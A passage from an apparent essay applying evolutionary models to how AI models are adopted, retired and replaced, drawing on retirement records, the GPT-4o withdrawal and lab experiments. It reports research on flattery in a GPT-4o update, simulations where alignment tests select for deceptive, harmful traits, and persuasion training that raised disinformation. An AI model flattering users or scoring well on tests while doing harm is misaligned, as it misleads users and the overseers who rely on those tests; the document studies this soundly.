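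OpenRouter's records contain one example of how much an app maker's choice of model can matter. For most of 2025, programming often made up more than 80% of the use of xAI's models. In late November, the mix suddenly broadened to include more role-play, technology and academic questions. At about the same time, several consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free, so people who picked those apps got the model with them. Aubakirova and colleagues think this probably brought in many users who weren't developers.

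OpenAI runs the GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, and also supplies the models used in it. The store lists custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions, documents or tools. Many are variants in the narrowest sense, with the same weights but a different system prompt. They compete with one another for users, but other developers' models cannot compete there. When OpenAI replaces a model, all the custom GPTs that run on it change.

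Preinstalled assistants give users even less choice. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones went on sale in early 2025 with Google's Gemini as the assistant behind the side button. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would underlie a new version of Siri. One contract between two companies can thus change the model on millions of phones. In a replacement graph, such a default is a single slot with heavy traffic, because the phones' owners don't each choose the model. They can usually install a different assistant, but they have to look for one.

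### Cloud catalogues

Many large companies get their models from a cloud provider's catalogue, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The provider decides which models to list, and a company that buys only from that catalogue can't fill a slot with an unlisted model. Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure also host models for OpenRouter, so its rankings include part of their traffic, but they leave out requests that customers send straight to a cloud provider. Yicai Global notes that the rankings also exclude developers' own APIs, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps. A model could therefore fill most corporate slots and barely appear in the rankings.

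## What retirement records show about how models are removed

Download counts and router logs show which models people adopt, but not why a model leaves a slot. The best public evidence on removal comes from the developers of closed models. Closed models run only on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so withdrawing one removes it from every slot it still holds there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore publish retirement dates, usually in advance.

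### How long models stay in service

A *deprecation* is a developer's notice that it will withdraw a model, and the *retirement* is the withdrawal itself. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises 60 days. On Vertex AI, Google announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and stops admitting new users a month before that date.

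The table lists ten models in order of age. The dates come from OpenAI's current list, an earlier and fuller version of it (OpenAI's *Deprecations*), Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's release notes. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro's withdrawal come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notes.

| Model | Available from | Notice | Retirement | Named successor | Service life (months) |
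|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 13, 2023 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.3 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 6, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | February 18, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.8 |
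| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14.0 |
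| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.8 |

For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the first date is the one in the model's identifier. The date in an Anthropic identifier can be a few weeks before the model's launch, so the service lives calculated for some Anthropic models are slightly too long.

The average service life is 18.7 months and the median 16.8. The newer models in the table had shorter lives, partly because a model released in 2025 can appear among the retired ones only if it was retired quickly. In the extreme case, Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash 56 days after introducing it as its most intelligent "workhorse" model.

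OpenAI is giving three months' notice before it withdraws GPT-4o from its API in January 2027, although it promises six months for generally available models. Its policy allows exceptions for safety and compliance, but OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list of retirements.

The successor column needs more caution than the dates, because developers revise it. An early version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, quoted in the developer forum thread *Clarification needed*, listed GPT-5.5 as GPT-5's successor. In August 2026 *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers who followed the advice at different times therefore ended up on different models. Anthropic now recommends Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Claude Opus 3, but Opus 4.8 came out nearly five months after Opus 3 was retired. The column gives the developer's current recommendation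 for remaining customers and doesn't record which models most customers moved to.

One thing doesn't change when the developers revise these lists. Every successor in the table comes from the company that made the retired model.

### The October 2026 shut-off

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI shut off seventeen entries on its API list, as *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days later. Eleven were OpenAI's own models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and o4-mini. The other six were groups of fine-tuned models. An entry such as "ft-gpt-4" covers every fine-tune customers had made from GPT-4, so the number of variants that disappeared was certainly much larger than seventeen, though OpenAI doesn't publish that number.

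Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned customers about a confusing sentence on OpenAI's page that said their fine-tuned models were "not affected". The sentence belonged to notices from earlier years. Fine-tuned models now retire with the model they were made from.

A customer who loses a fine-tune can't move it to the successor. OpenAI recommends a newer base model, which the customer has to fine-tune on the same data. That option ends on January 6, 2027, when OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning to its last eligible customers. GPT-4o and its fine-tunes retire eight days later, so an owner who waits for the shutdown will have no self-serve way to build a replacement at OpenAI. Google ended tuning on its Gemini API in May 2025, when it shut down the last model that allowed it.

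When a closed developer retires a model, it also removes every variant derived from that model, however well individual variants were doing. It shuts down a fine-tune that its owner considered irreplaceable on the same day as one that nobody had used for a year.

### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. According to the release notes, old conversations with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

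Users protested within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had spent months learning its quirks and building prompts around them. Many also objected to how OpenAI made the change, because they had paid for a choice of models and lost it overnight.

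The posts came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The posts show why some people wanted GPT-4o back, but not how many did.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch its usage to decide how long to support it. Four days later the model was available to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

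After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, GPT-5 remained the default, and only paying users could choose GPT-4o. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected. People who valued GPT-4o mainly for such conversations therefore lost some of the access they had regained.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would make its final withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT fifteen days later. Its reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure does not show how many people would have used GPT-4o if it had still been free or the default. In a service of ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

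OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after 641 days. Business customers could still use it in custom GPTs until April 3. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company automatically moved custom GPTs that ran on a retired model to the closest newer one. The protest continued after the removal, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to the end of March 2026.

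App makers could still use GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI is retiring it in stages. OpenAI removed the original version in the October shut-off and will remove the two remaining versions, from August and November 2024, on January 14, 2027. It named GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to the original and GPT-6 Luna as the successor to the other two. OpenAI also recommends Luna to users of its small "nano" models, so different versions of GPT-4o have successors from opposite ends of the product range.

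### Names that move to a newer model

OpenRouter's name for the latest Opus is an alias, and model developers also offer aliases. Google switched its alias "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An app that requested this alias changed models twice, and its maker may have learned of the changes only from users' complaints.

Other aliases are short names for one version and are retired with it. Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-5" retires on the same day as the dated identifier it stands for. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether "gpt-5-mini" would remain available after the dated version behind it was shut down. OpenAI's current list gives both the same shutdown date.

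Naming an exact version used to protect an app from silent changes. At OpenAI and Anthropic it still does, because requests to a retired model fail and the app's maker notices. But Google has begun to redirect exact names too. Requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to 3.8 Flash since October 8, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone there since December 1, at the new model's prices. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on October 13 as its most capable model, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. Carbon has the same price per token but may use more tokens on a difficult task, which can raise the customer's bill.

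An app redirected to a successor model may stop working properly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, for example, handles some settings differently, and Google told customers to check their code for breaking changes.

A model's retirement schedule can also differ between platforms. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed part of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models. A customer on Google's developer forum pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that one Google platform listed an October 2026 retirement for that model while another listed none.

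OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT under an unchanged name, and in April 2025 it rolled back one update for excessive flattery. App makers could get the current ChatGPT version through the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest". OpenAI had announced that it planned to bring the ChatGPT improvements to a dated version, but by the time of Wu's study it hadn't. When it removed the alias on February 17, 2026, four days after withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the public, including users who wanted the model back, lost access to its late version. The API versions that remained were all from 2024.

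### Preserved weights and abandoned files

A retired model's files may still exist. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, but it has committed to preserving the retired models' weights long term and hopes to make the models publicly available again. It says this is partly because retirement hurts users who value a particular model, takes it away from researchers who need it for comparisons, and may pose risks to safety and to the models' welfare.

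Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. It reported that in a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral feelings about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

In the Moran process, a variant that has lost its last slot can return only as a new mutant, but a developer that has stored a model's weights can bring it back at any time. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it. OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep a model after its shutdown date. A model that is only stored serves no users, so it holds no slots until the developer runs it again.

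With open weights, the developer loses this control once someone downloads the model. It can delete its repository from a hub, but not the copies on other people's machines. It also has little reason to delete anything, since an unused file takes up some storage, while an unused model on a server ties up expensive chips. In the August 2026 data from Hugging Face, about 2.5 million models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads were still on the hub. Their owners had evidently abandoned them. Nobody has published a count of deleted models to compare with this figure, but the incentives all favour abandoning models over deleting them.

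Variants of open models also depend less on their parents. A full fine-tune contains its own copy of the weights and keeps working if the parent's repository disappears. An adapter needs the parent's weights to run, but anyone who has saved those can go on using it. An app built on an open model therefore loses it mainly when somebody chooses to replace it, or when the company hosting it stops doing so and no other host takes over.

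### Which removals fit which update rule

Developers usually leave an old model running for months after releasing a better one. Anthropic released five newer Opus models between February and September 2026, before announcing in November that it would retire Opus 4.5. Each release gave customers a reason to switch while their old model still worked. If a customer switched, a copy of the new model replaced a copy of the old one, as in birth-death updating, where the birth comes first.

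Developers can also stop an old model from spreading before they remove it. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, saying this would preserve capacity. It stressed that the models weren't deprecated, but six weeks later it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. In the meantime, Google's decision had cut their relative fitness close to zero, because they kept their existing slots but could hardly gain new ones.

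A dated withdrawal that leaves the choice of replacement to the customer is the clearest real example of death-birth updating. Anthropic tells customers of a retiring model to move to the recommended replacement "or another active model", and they are also free to move to a competitor. Most look for a replacement during the notice period, before the slot is empty, but this is still death-birth updating because the retiring model can't keep the slot, however good it is.

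Fitness in that contest includes convenience as well as quality, which gives the recommended successor an advantage. It comes with a migration guide and often needs few code changes, and OpenAI offers a tool that lets its coding agent, Codex, carry out the move.

**Fitness affects removal.** In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire a set of older models "with declining usage". Retiring less popular models sooner is close to Db updating, in which only removal depends on fitness. If customers then choose the replacement on its merits, fitness affects both removal and replacement. GPT-4o's final withdrawal from ChatGPT partly fits this pattern, since OpenAI cited usage of 0.1%. But low usage is an imperfect sign of low fitness, because the developer influences usage by choosing the default model and deciding who may use the old one.

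In a forced transfer, no variants compete. Examples include Google redirecting requests from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and ChatGPT conversations reopening in GPT-5. None of the four update rules describes this process, which resembles one-way distribution. Customers can still leave afterwards, but by then they are already using the successor.

One withdrawal can combine several of these cases. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, ordinary users went through a forced transfer. Those who responded by trying Google's Gemini were filling a vacancy (death first). App makers using the API could ignore the removal, or adopt GPT-5 because they preferred it (birth first).

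### A rough intrinsic death rate

A star with N slots always suppresses selection when the intrinsic death rate d exceeds 1/√N, a bound from Dew and Overton. Because d measures removal relative to copying, estimating it requires data on how often models are copied as well as retirement records.

The ten models in the table were in service for a total of 187 months. Google redirected two of them automatically, and customers had to find a replacement for the other eight. Those eight withdrawals amount to 0.043 per model per month, or one every 23 months of service.

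This sample leaves out models that are still in service, which could make the rate too high. As a check, Anthropic's records show that it retired eight models in the year to December 3, 2026, while its generally listed models were in service for a combined total of about 136 months. (This assumes each current model launched one year before the earliest retirement date Anthropic guarantees, and omits Mythos Preview, which has no such date.) That is 0.059 retirements per month of service, or one every 17 months of service. The two estimates are fairly close, so 0.05 per month is a reasonable round figure.

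Slots become empty at this rate only if they keep their model until it is retired. If nine in ten customers have already switched by then, the rate is about a tenth as high. The next table shows how many slots a star needs for the bound to guarantee that it suppresses selection. Smaller stars may also suppress selection.

| How often an incumbent makes a copy from each slot | All slots keep the model until retirement | One slot in ten does |
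|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| Once a month | 400 | 40,000 |
| Once a year | 3 | 280 |

The required number of slots ranges from three to three quarters of a million because nobody has measured how often one app's choice of model leads another app to adopt it, and developers rarely publish how many customers still use a model on its last day. The share remaining on the old model matters especially because the required number grows with the inverse of its square. If only 0.1% of slots still held the old model, as with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a star with monthly copying would need 400 million slots.

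So retirements could plausibly turn a large star of slow-moving corporate apps into a suppressor of selection. This is much less likely among hobbyists and start-ups that switch models every few weeks, and even less likely among users of open weights, whose models have no retirement date.

The bound also assumes that slots empty independently and that every variant's slots are equally likely to empty. A shutdown empties all of a model's slots on the same day, and it nearly always hits an old model. Nine of the ten models in the table were in service for at least a year. In Dew and Overton's model, a retirement can also wipe out a newcomer while it is still rare, but newcomers seldom face that risk under the actual schedules. The incumbent's slots go to whichever newer models are available at the deadline, including some that customers would never have chosen over the old one.

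## What controlled experiments show about selection among AI agents and products

Usage and retirement records combine the effects of selection, chance, market growth and developers' decisions. An experimenter can separate these effects by running the same population many times, changing one rule, and comparing the outcome with that of a population in which no trait gives an advantage.

### Twenty agents in a market for arithmetic

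In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim and colleagues gave 20 AI agents the same problem each round, such as subtracting one product of five-digit numbers from another. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each of three conditions had ten runs of 25 rounds.

In the two market conditions, every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The accuracy market charged 500 units for a wrong answer, while the token market charged one unit for each token the agent wrote and nothing for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the experimenters drew a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite that parent's prompt with some variation. The agents didn't know the payment rules and had no memory,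 so they couldn't adapt on purpose.

The neutral condition had no payments. Two random agents left each round, and the replacements got rewritten copies of random agents' prompts.

An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers at the start bankrupted it. An agent in the token market broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer, so they were heading for bankruptcy in both markets.

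| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Replacements per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with surviving descendants | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Leading founder's share of the final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though it did not affect selection there. Claude usually has to write out its working to get long multiplications right, so a prompt that suppresses the working saves tokens but produces wrong answers. Late prompts in the token market included phrases like "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and it was about as strong in the neutral condition.

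Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, about half the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The neutral rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.117, up from 0.039). But without the neutral condition, readers would have attributed the whole rise in the accuracy market to selection. Claude may tend to add instructions to work carefully when it rewrites a prompt, much as people who fine-tune models on a hub tend to make the same changes as one another. The evidence for selection is strongest in the token market, where both traits moved against this tendency.

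In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Drift can also reduce the number of founders with surviving descendants, but it does so slowly. When the final agents' ancestry is traced backwards under drift, each replacement merges two of the k remaining lines with probability k(k − 1)/(20 × 19), so drift alone would need 361 replacements on average to leave one founder. The token-market runs had about 48, after which drift should leave about six founders, close to the 6.7 in the neutral condition. The accuracy market had about 19 replacements, after which drift should leave about ten founders, but only 5.1 had surviving descendants. Selection therefore roughly halved the number of founders there, although the direct comparison with the neutral condition (5.1 against 6.7) makes the effect look small.

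A founder's lineage taking over isn't quite fixation in the Moran sense, because Claude rewrote every copy and the descendants had different prompts.

In both markets, removal came first. Agents with low balances left and agents with high profits were copied, so fitness affected both events. In the two-letter notation this is DB updating, and the neutral condition is db, though the match is loose because several agents could leave in the same round and agents outside the top five could not be parents. A copy of any top-five agent could fill any vacancy, so the population was well mixed. The experiment therefore tests selection but not the effect of network structure.

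### Training on an audience's approval

A developer can also select among a single model's outputs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, each model wrote two messages, and 20 readers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose between them. They then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked messages on new subjects for five kinds of harmful content.

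The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training with text feedback, they beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6% even as the posts became more popular.

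Two of the three trade-offs in the paper's abstract combine results from different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained on the readers' choices alone, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the elections task, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% in votes. The relative increases can also sound larger than they are. The 14.0% rise, for example, is about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

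El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims and populism rose again on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but it doesn't establish that people reward false claims. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications.

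As in the arithmetic market, rewarding one trait also changed an unrewarded one. Here, though, no variants competed and none were replaced.

### When a test measures the wrong thing

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats safety testing as a form of selection. The simulation uses no language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how well it scores on an alignment test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. Models with higher test scores leave more offspring. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well and does harm.

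In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. Before any selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The share of beliefs that score well on the test but do harm starts at 25% for a test unrelated to real value (ρ = 0), 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. Selection with the unrelated test raises the share from 25% to about 35%, because it removes beliefs that score badly whether or not they do harm. The final share depends on how well the test tracks real value, and the strength of selection makes little difference.

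Eicher also drew beliefs from three clusters, one of them deceptive. When that cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% were deceptive at the end. The real increase was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the other two clusters overlap with the deceptive region, so the starting share was presumably above 10%.

Improving the test's correlation with real value reduced deception by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value. Combining both changes with mutation cut deception by 8.7 points and raised real value, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher concludes that this combination significantly improved all three measures, but the paper's statistical test found no difference in scores. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are needed. The simulation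 also assumes a well-mixed population.

### How download counts make success unpredictable

The best experiments on popularity come from outside AI. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, the Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs and download those they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

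In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads. Showing download counts made success more unequal in every world, and ranking the songs by downloads strengthened the effect. Success also became less predictable, since a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

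This can happen even without any difference in quality. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks one with probability proportional to its downloads so far. In the long run, the first song's share of downloads is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

Quality can still regain some influence over popularity. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later inverted the popularity figures shown to some of 12,207 participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular did become popular, but the best songs eventually recovered. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt later reanalyzed the original data and found that, in 15 of 16 worlds, downloads followed the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first.

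Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, replicated the main results with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. Visible vote counts raised the Gini coefficient by 0.08 from a baseline of about 0.62 and made success less predictable. Only 549 people voted, about half the planned number, and the team chose its measure of unpredictability after seeing how sparse the data were.

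Epstein and colleagues discuss a follow-up experiment with only ten songs in which popularity made no difference, probably because participants could try every song. They also cite one finding that an item's position in a list matters about twice as much as its count, and another that counts influence which songs people try but not whether they download a song after hearing it.

### AI agents follow the crowd more than people do

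Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran a version of the Music Lab with 168,480 AI agents. For each of 13 language models, agents assigned different ages, countries and musical tastes chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In some worlds they saw each song's current number of recommendations, and in others the songs were also ranked by that number.

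The team measured how far recommendations shifted from those of agents that saw no counts. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as among the Music Lab's human participants when the list was in random order, and four times as large when it was ranked. Stronger models followed the crowd less. GPT-5 was close to the human level under ranking, while the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far as people did. Unlike the human worlds, the AI worlds showed no reliable tendency to correct themselves.

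The comparison with people is rough because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and recommended songs. The comparison among models is more reliable, since all 13 had the same task. Each population ran on a single model, so the results may not hold for populations that mix models.

### What this suggests about charts of AI models

A ranking of AI models by tokens or downloads displays a count and orders the models by it, as the second Music Lab experiment did with songs. If app makers choose from the top of such a list, a model's rate of copying depends partly on how common it already is. An estimate of its relative fitness, r, then reflects both the model's own appeal and its position on the list. Two equally good models could fare very differently after launch because of a few early customers.

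The effect should be strongest where people have too many options to test. An app maker choosing among ten leading models can try them all, as participants could in the experiment with ten songs. Nobody can try all 3 million files on a hub, so counts and list positions probably matter far more there. Coding agents that fetch models from hubs may add to the problem, particularly if they run on weaker models.

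App makers also have better evidence than music fans, because they can test a model on their own tasks. So among those who do, a chart is more likely to delay the adoption of a better model than to prevent it.

A chart's designer can make success depend less on luck without hiding popularity. In the theoretical model of *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), a market becomes predictable when it ranks items by quality instead of popularity, even if people see what others chose. Success is still concentrated in a few items, but they are the best ones. To rank this way, a hub would need a trustworthy measure of quality. Eicher's simulation shows what can happen when the measure is poor.

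None of the popularity experiments involved slots. A participant could download one song without giving up another, so the experiments cover differential copying but not replacement.

### Stars in the laboratory

Biologists have begun to test directly how network shape affects the spread of mutations. In *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023) connected four populations of bacteria either as a star or as a well-mixed network. They introduced an antibiotic-resistant mutant with a fitness advantage of about 20% into an outer population, at one cell per thousand, and moved bacteria between populations every day.

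The result depended on the share of bacteria that migrated. At 20% or 30%, the mutant spread faster in the well-mixed network. At 1% and 10% there was no clear difference. At 0.01% and below, it spread modestly faster on the star, but the lead disappeared within days. In tests that varied the direction of migration, the star sped up the mutant's spread only if migration was rare and more bacteria moved into the centre than out of it. This matches the theory for stars in which each node is a group. However, the experiment measured how fast the mutant spread over a few days, not how often it took over.

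In *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024) use a model based on how laboratories transfer bacteria, and propose further experiments to test whether a star graph with unequal flows suppresses selection.

In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Chakraborty, Kassen and Desai (2026) let mutations arise naturally for about 100 generations, with eight replicates of each treatment. Small populations adapted up to 1.5 times as fast on a star as in a well-mixed network. Large populations showed no difference, probably because many beneficial mutations competed at once. A market with several strong releases a month may be more like the large populations. If so, a star would offer little advantage, even if copying came first and flow was mostly inward.

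### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run a test of this kind with AI agents. The arithmetic market would be a convenient starting point:

1. Choose two system prompts and measure what each earns. If a right answer pays 100 units and a wrong one nothing, a prompt that is right 60% of the time has an r of about 1.5 against one that is right 40% of the time.
2. Arrange 20 slots as a star, with one centre and 19 outer slots, or as a well-mixed population. Put the better prompt in one random slot and the other prompt in the remaining 19.
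3. Apply one update rule, with exact copies, until a single prompt fills every slot.
4. Repeat with new random starts, and again with two equally good prompts as a neutral control.

The existing theory predicts how often the better prompt will take over. In the neutral control, the takeover rate should be 5% throughout. The last row shows the case where fitness affects both events, as it did in the arithmetic market.

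| Rule | Well mixed | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Bd: copying first, fitter prompts copied more often | 33% | 51% |
| bD: copying first, less fit prompts replaced more often | 32% | 31% |
| dB: removal first, fitter neighbours fill the slot more often | 32% | 7% |
| Db: removal first, less fit prompts removed more often | 33% | 8% |
| DB: removal first, fitness affects both events | 54% | 11% |

Ten runs per condition would be far too few. Under Bd updating, detecting the difference between 33% and 51% with the usual 80% power takes about 120 runs per network. Under dB updating, about 40 would be enough. With r = 1.1 instead of 1.5, the Bd comparison would take nearly 600 runs per network.

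If the experimenter sets every copying probability by formula, the outcome follows from the mathematics, and using agents adds no information. The experiment becomes informative when it includes something the formulas leave out, such as earnings that vary with the problems, or other AI agents that decide which neighbour to copy, with or without a popularity chart.

Rewriting the prompts each time they are copied, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, would also change the prediction. When copying comes first, most new prompts would start in the centre of the star and soon disappear. A fair test would therefore introduce new prompts in random slots in some runs and through copying in others.

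A final variation would replace each slot with a group of agents and change how many copies flow into and out of the centre.

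## Which traits spread among deployed models

Models on the market differ in dozens of ways at once, whereas an experimenter can start a population with two prompts that differ in a single trait. A trait may therefore become common on the market for any of three reasons. Users may prefer models that have it, developers may train it into everything they release whether or not users want it, or it may spread alongside another trait, as wrong answers spread alongside short ones in the simulated market for arithmetic. Most of the field evidence fits more than one of these explanations.

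### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fed their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The outcome depends on how much each signal counts. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal takes two points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds one. Flattery then lowers the total score by one point if the signals have equal weight, but raises it by one point if the thumbs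 signal counts three times as much.

The update combined the new signal with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its standard behaviour tests also looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

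OpenAI trained sycophancy into GPT‑4o, partly from users' own ratings, and a small sample of users then preferred the result. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update reached them within two days under the name of the model they already had, and users outside the sample had no say in it. OpenAI withdrew the update just as quickly. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

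The episode is weaker evidence that flattery increases use. OpenAI tracks usage patterns as well as ratings in its trials, but it published no figures for either. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked one answer, but that person may not come back more often. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August were defending the post-rollback model, so their attachment doesn't settle whether flattery increases use.

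OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before launch, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These measures would select against sycophancy at OpenAI itself, the only place where selection can affect every ChatGPT user.

### Leaderboards that rank models by votes

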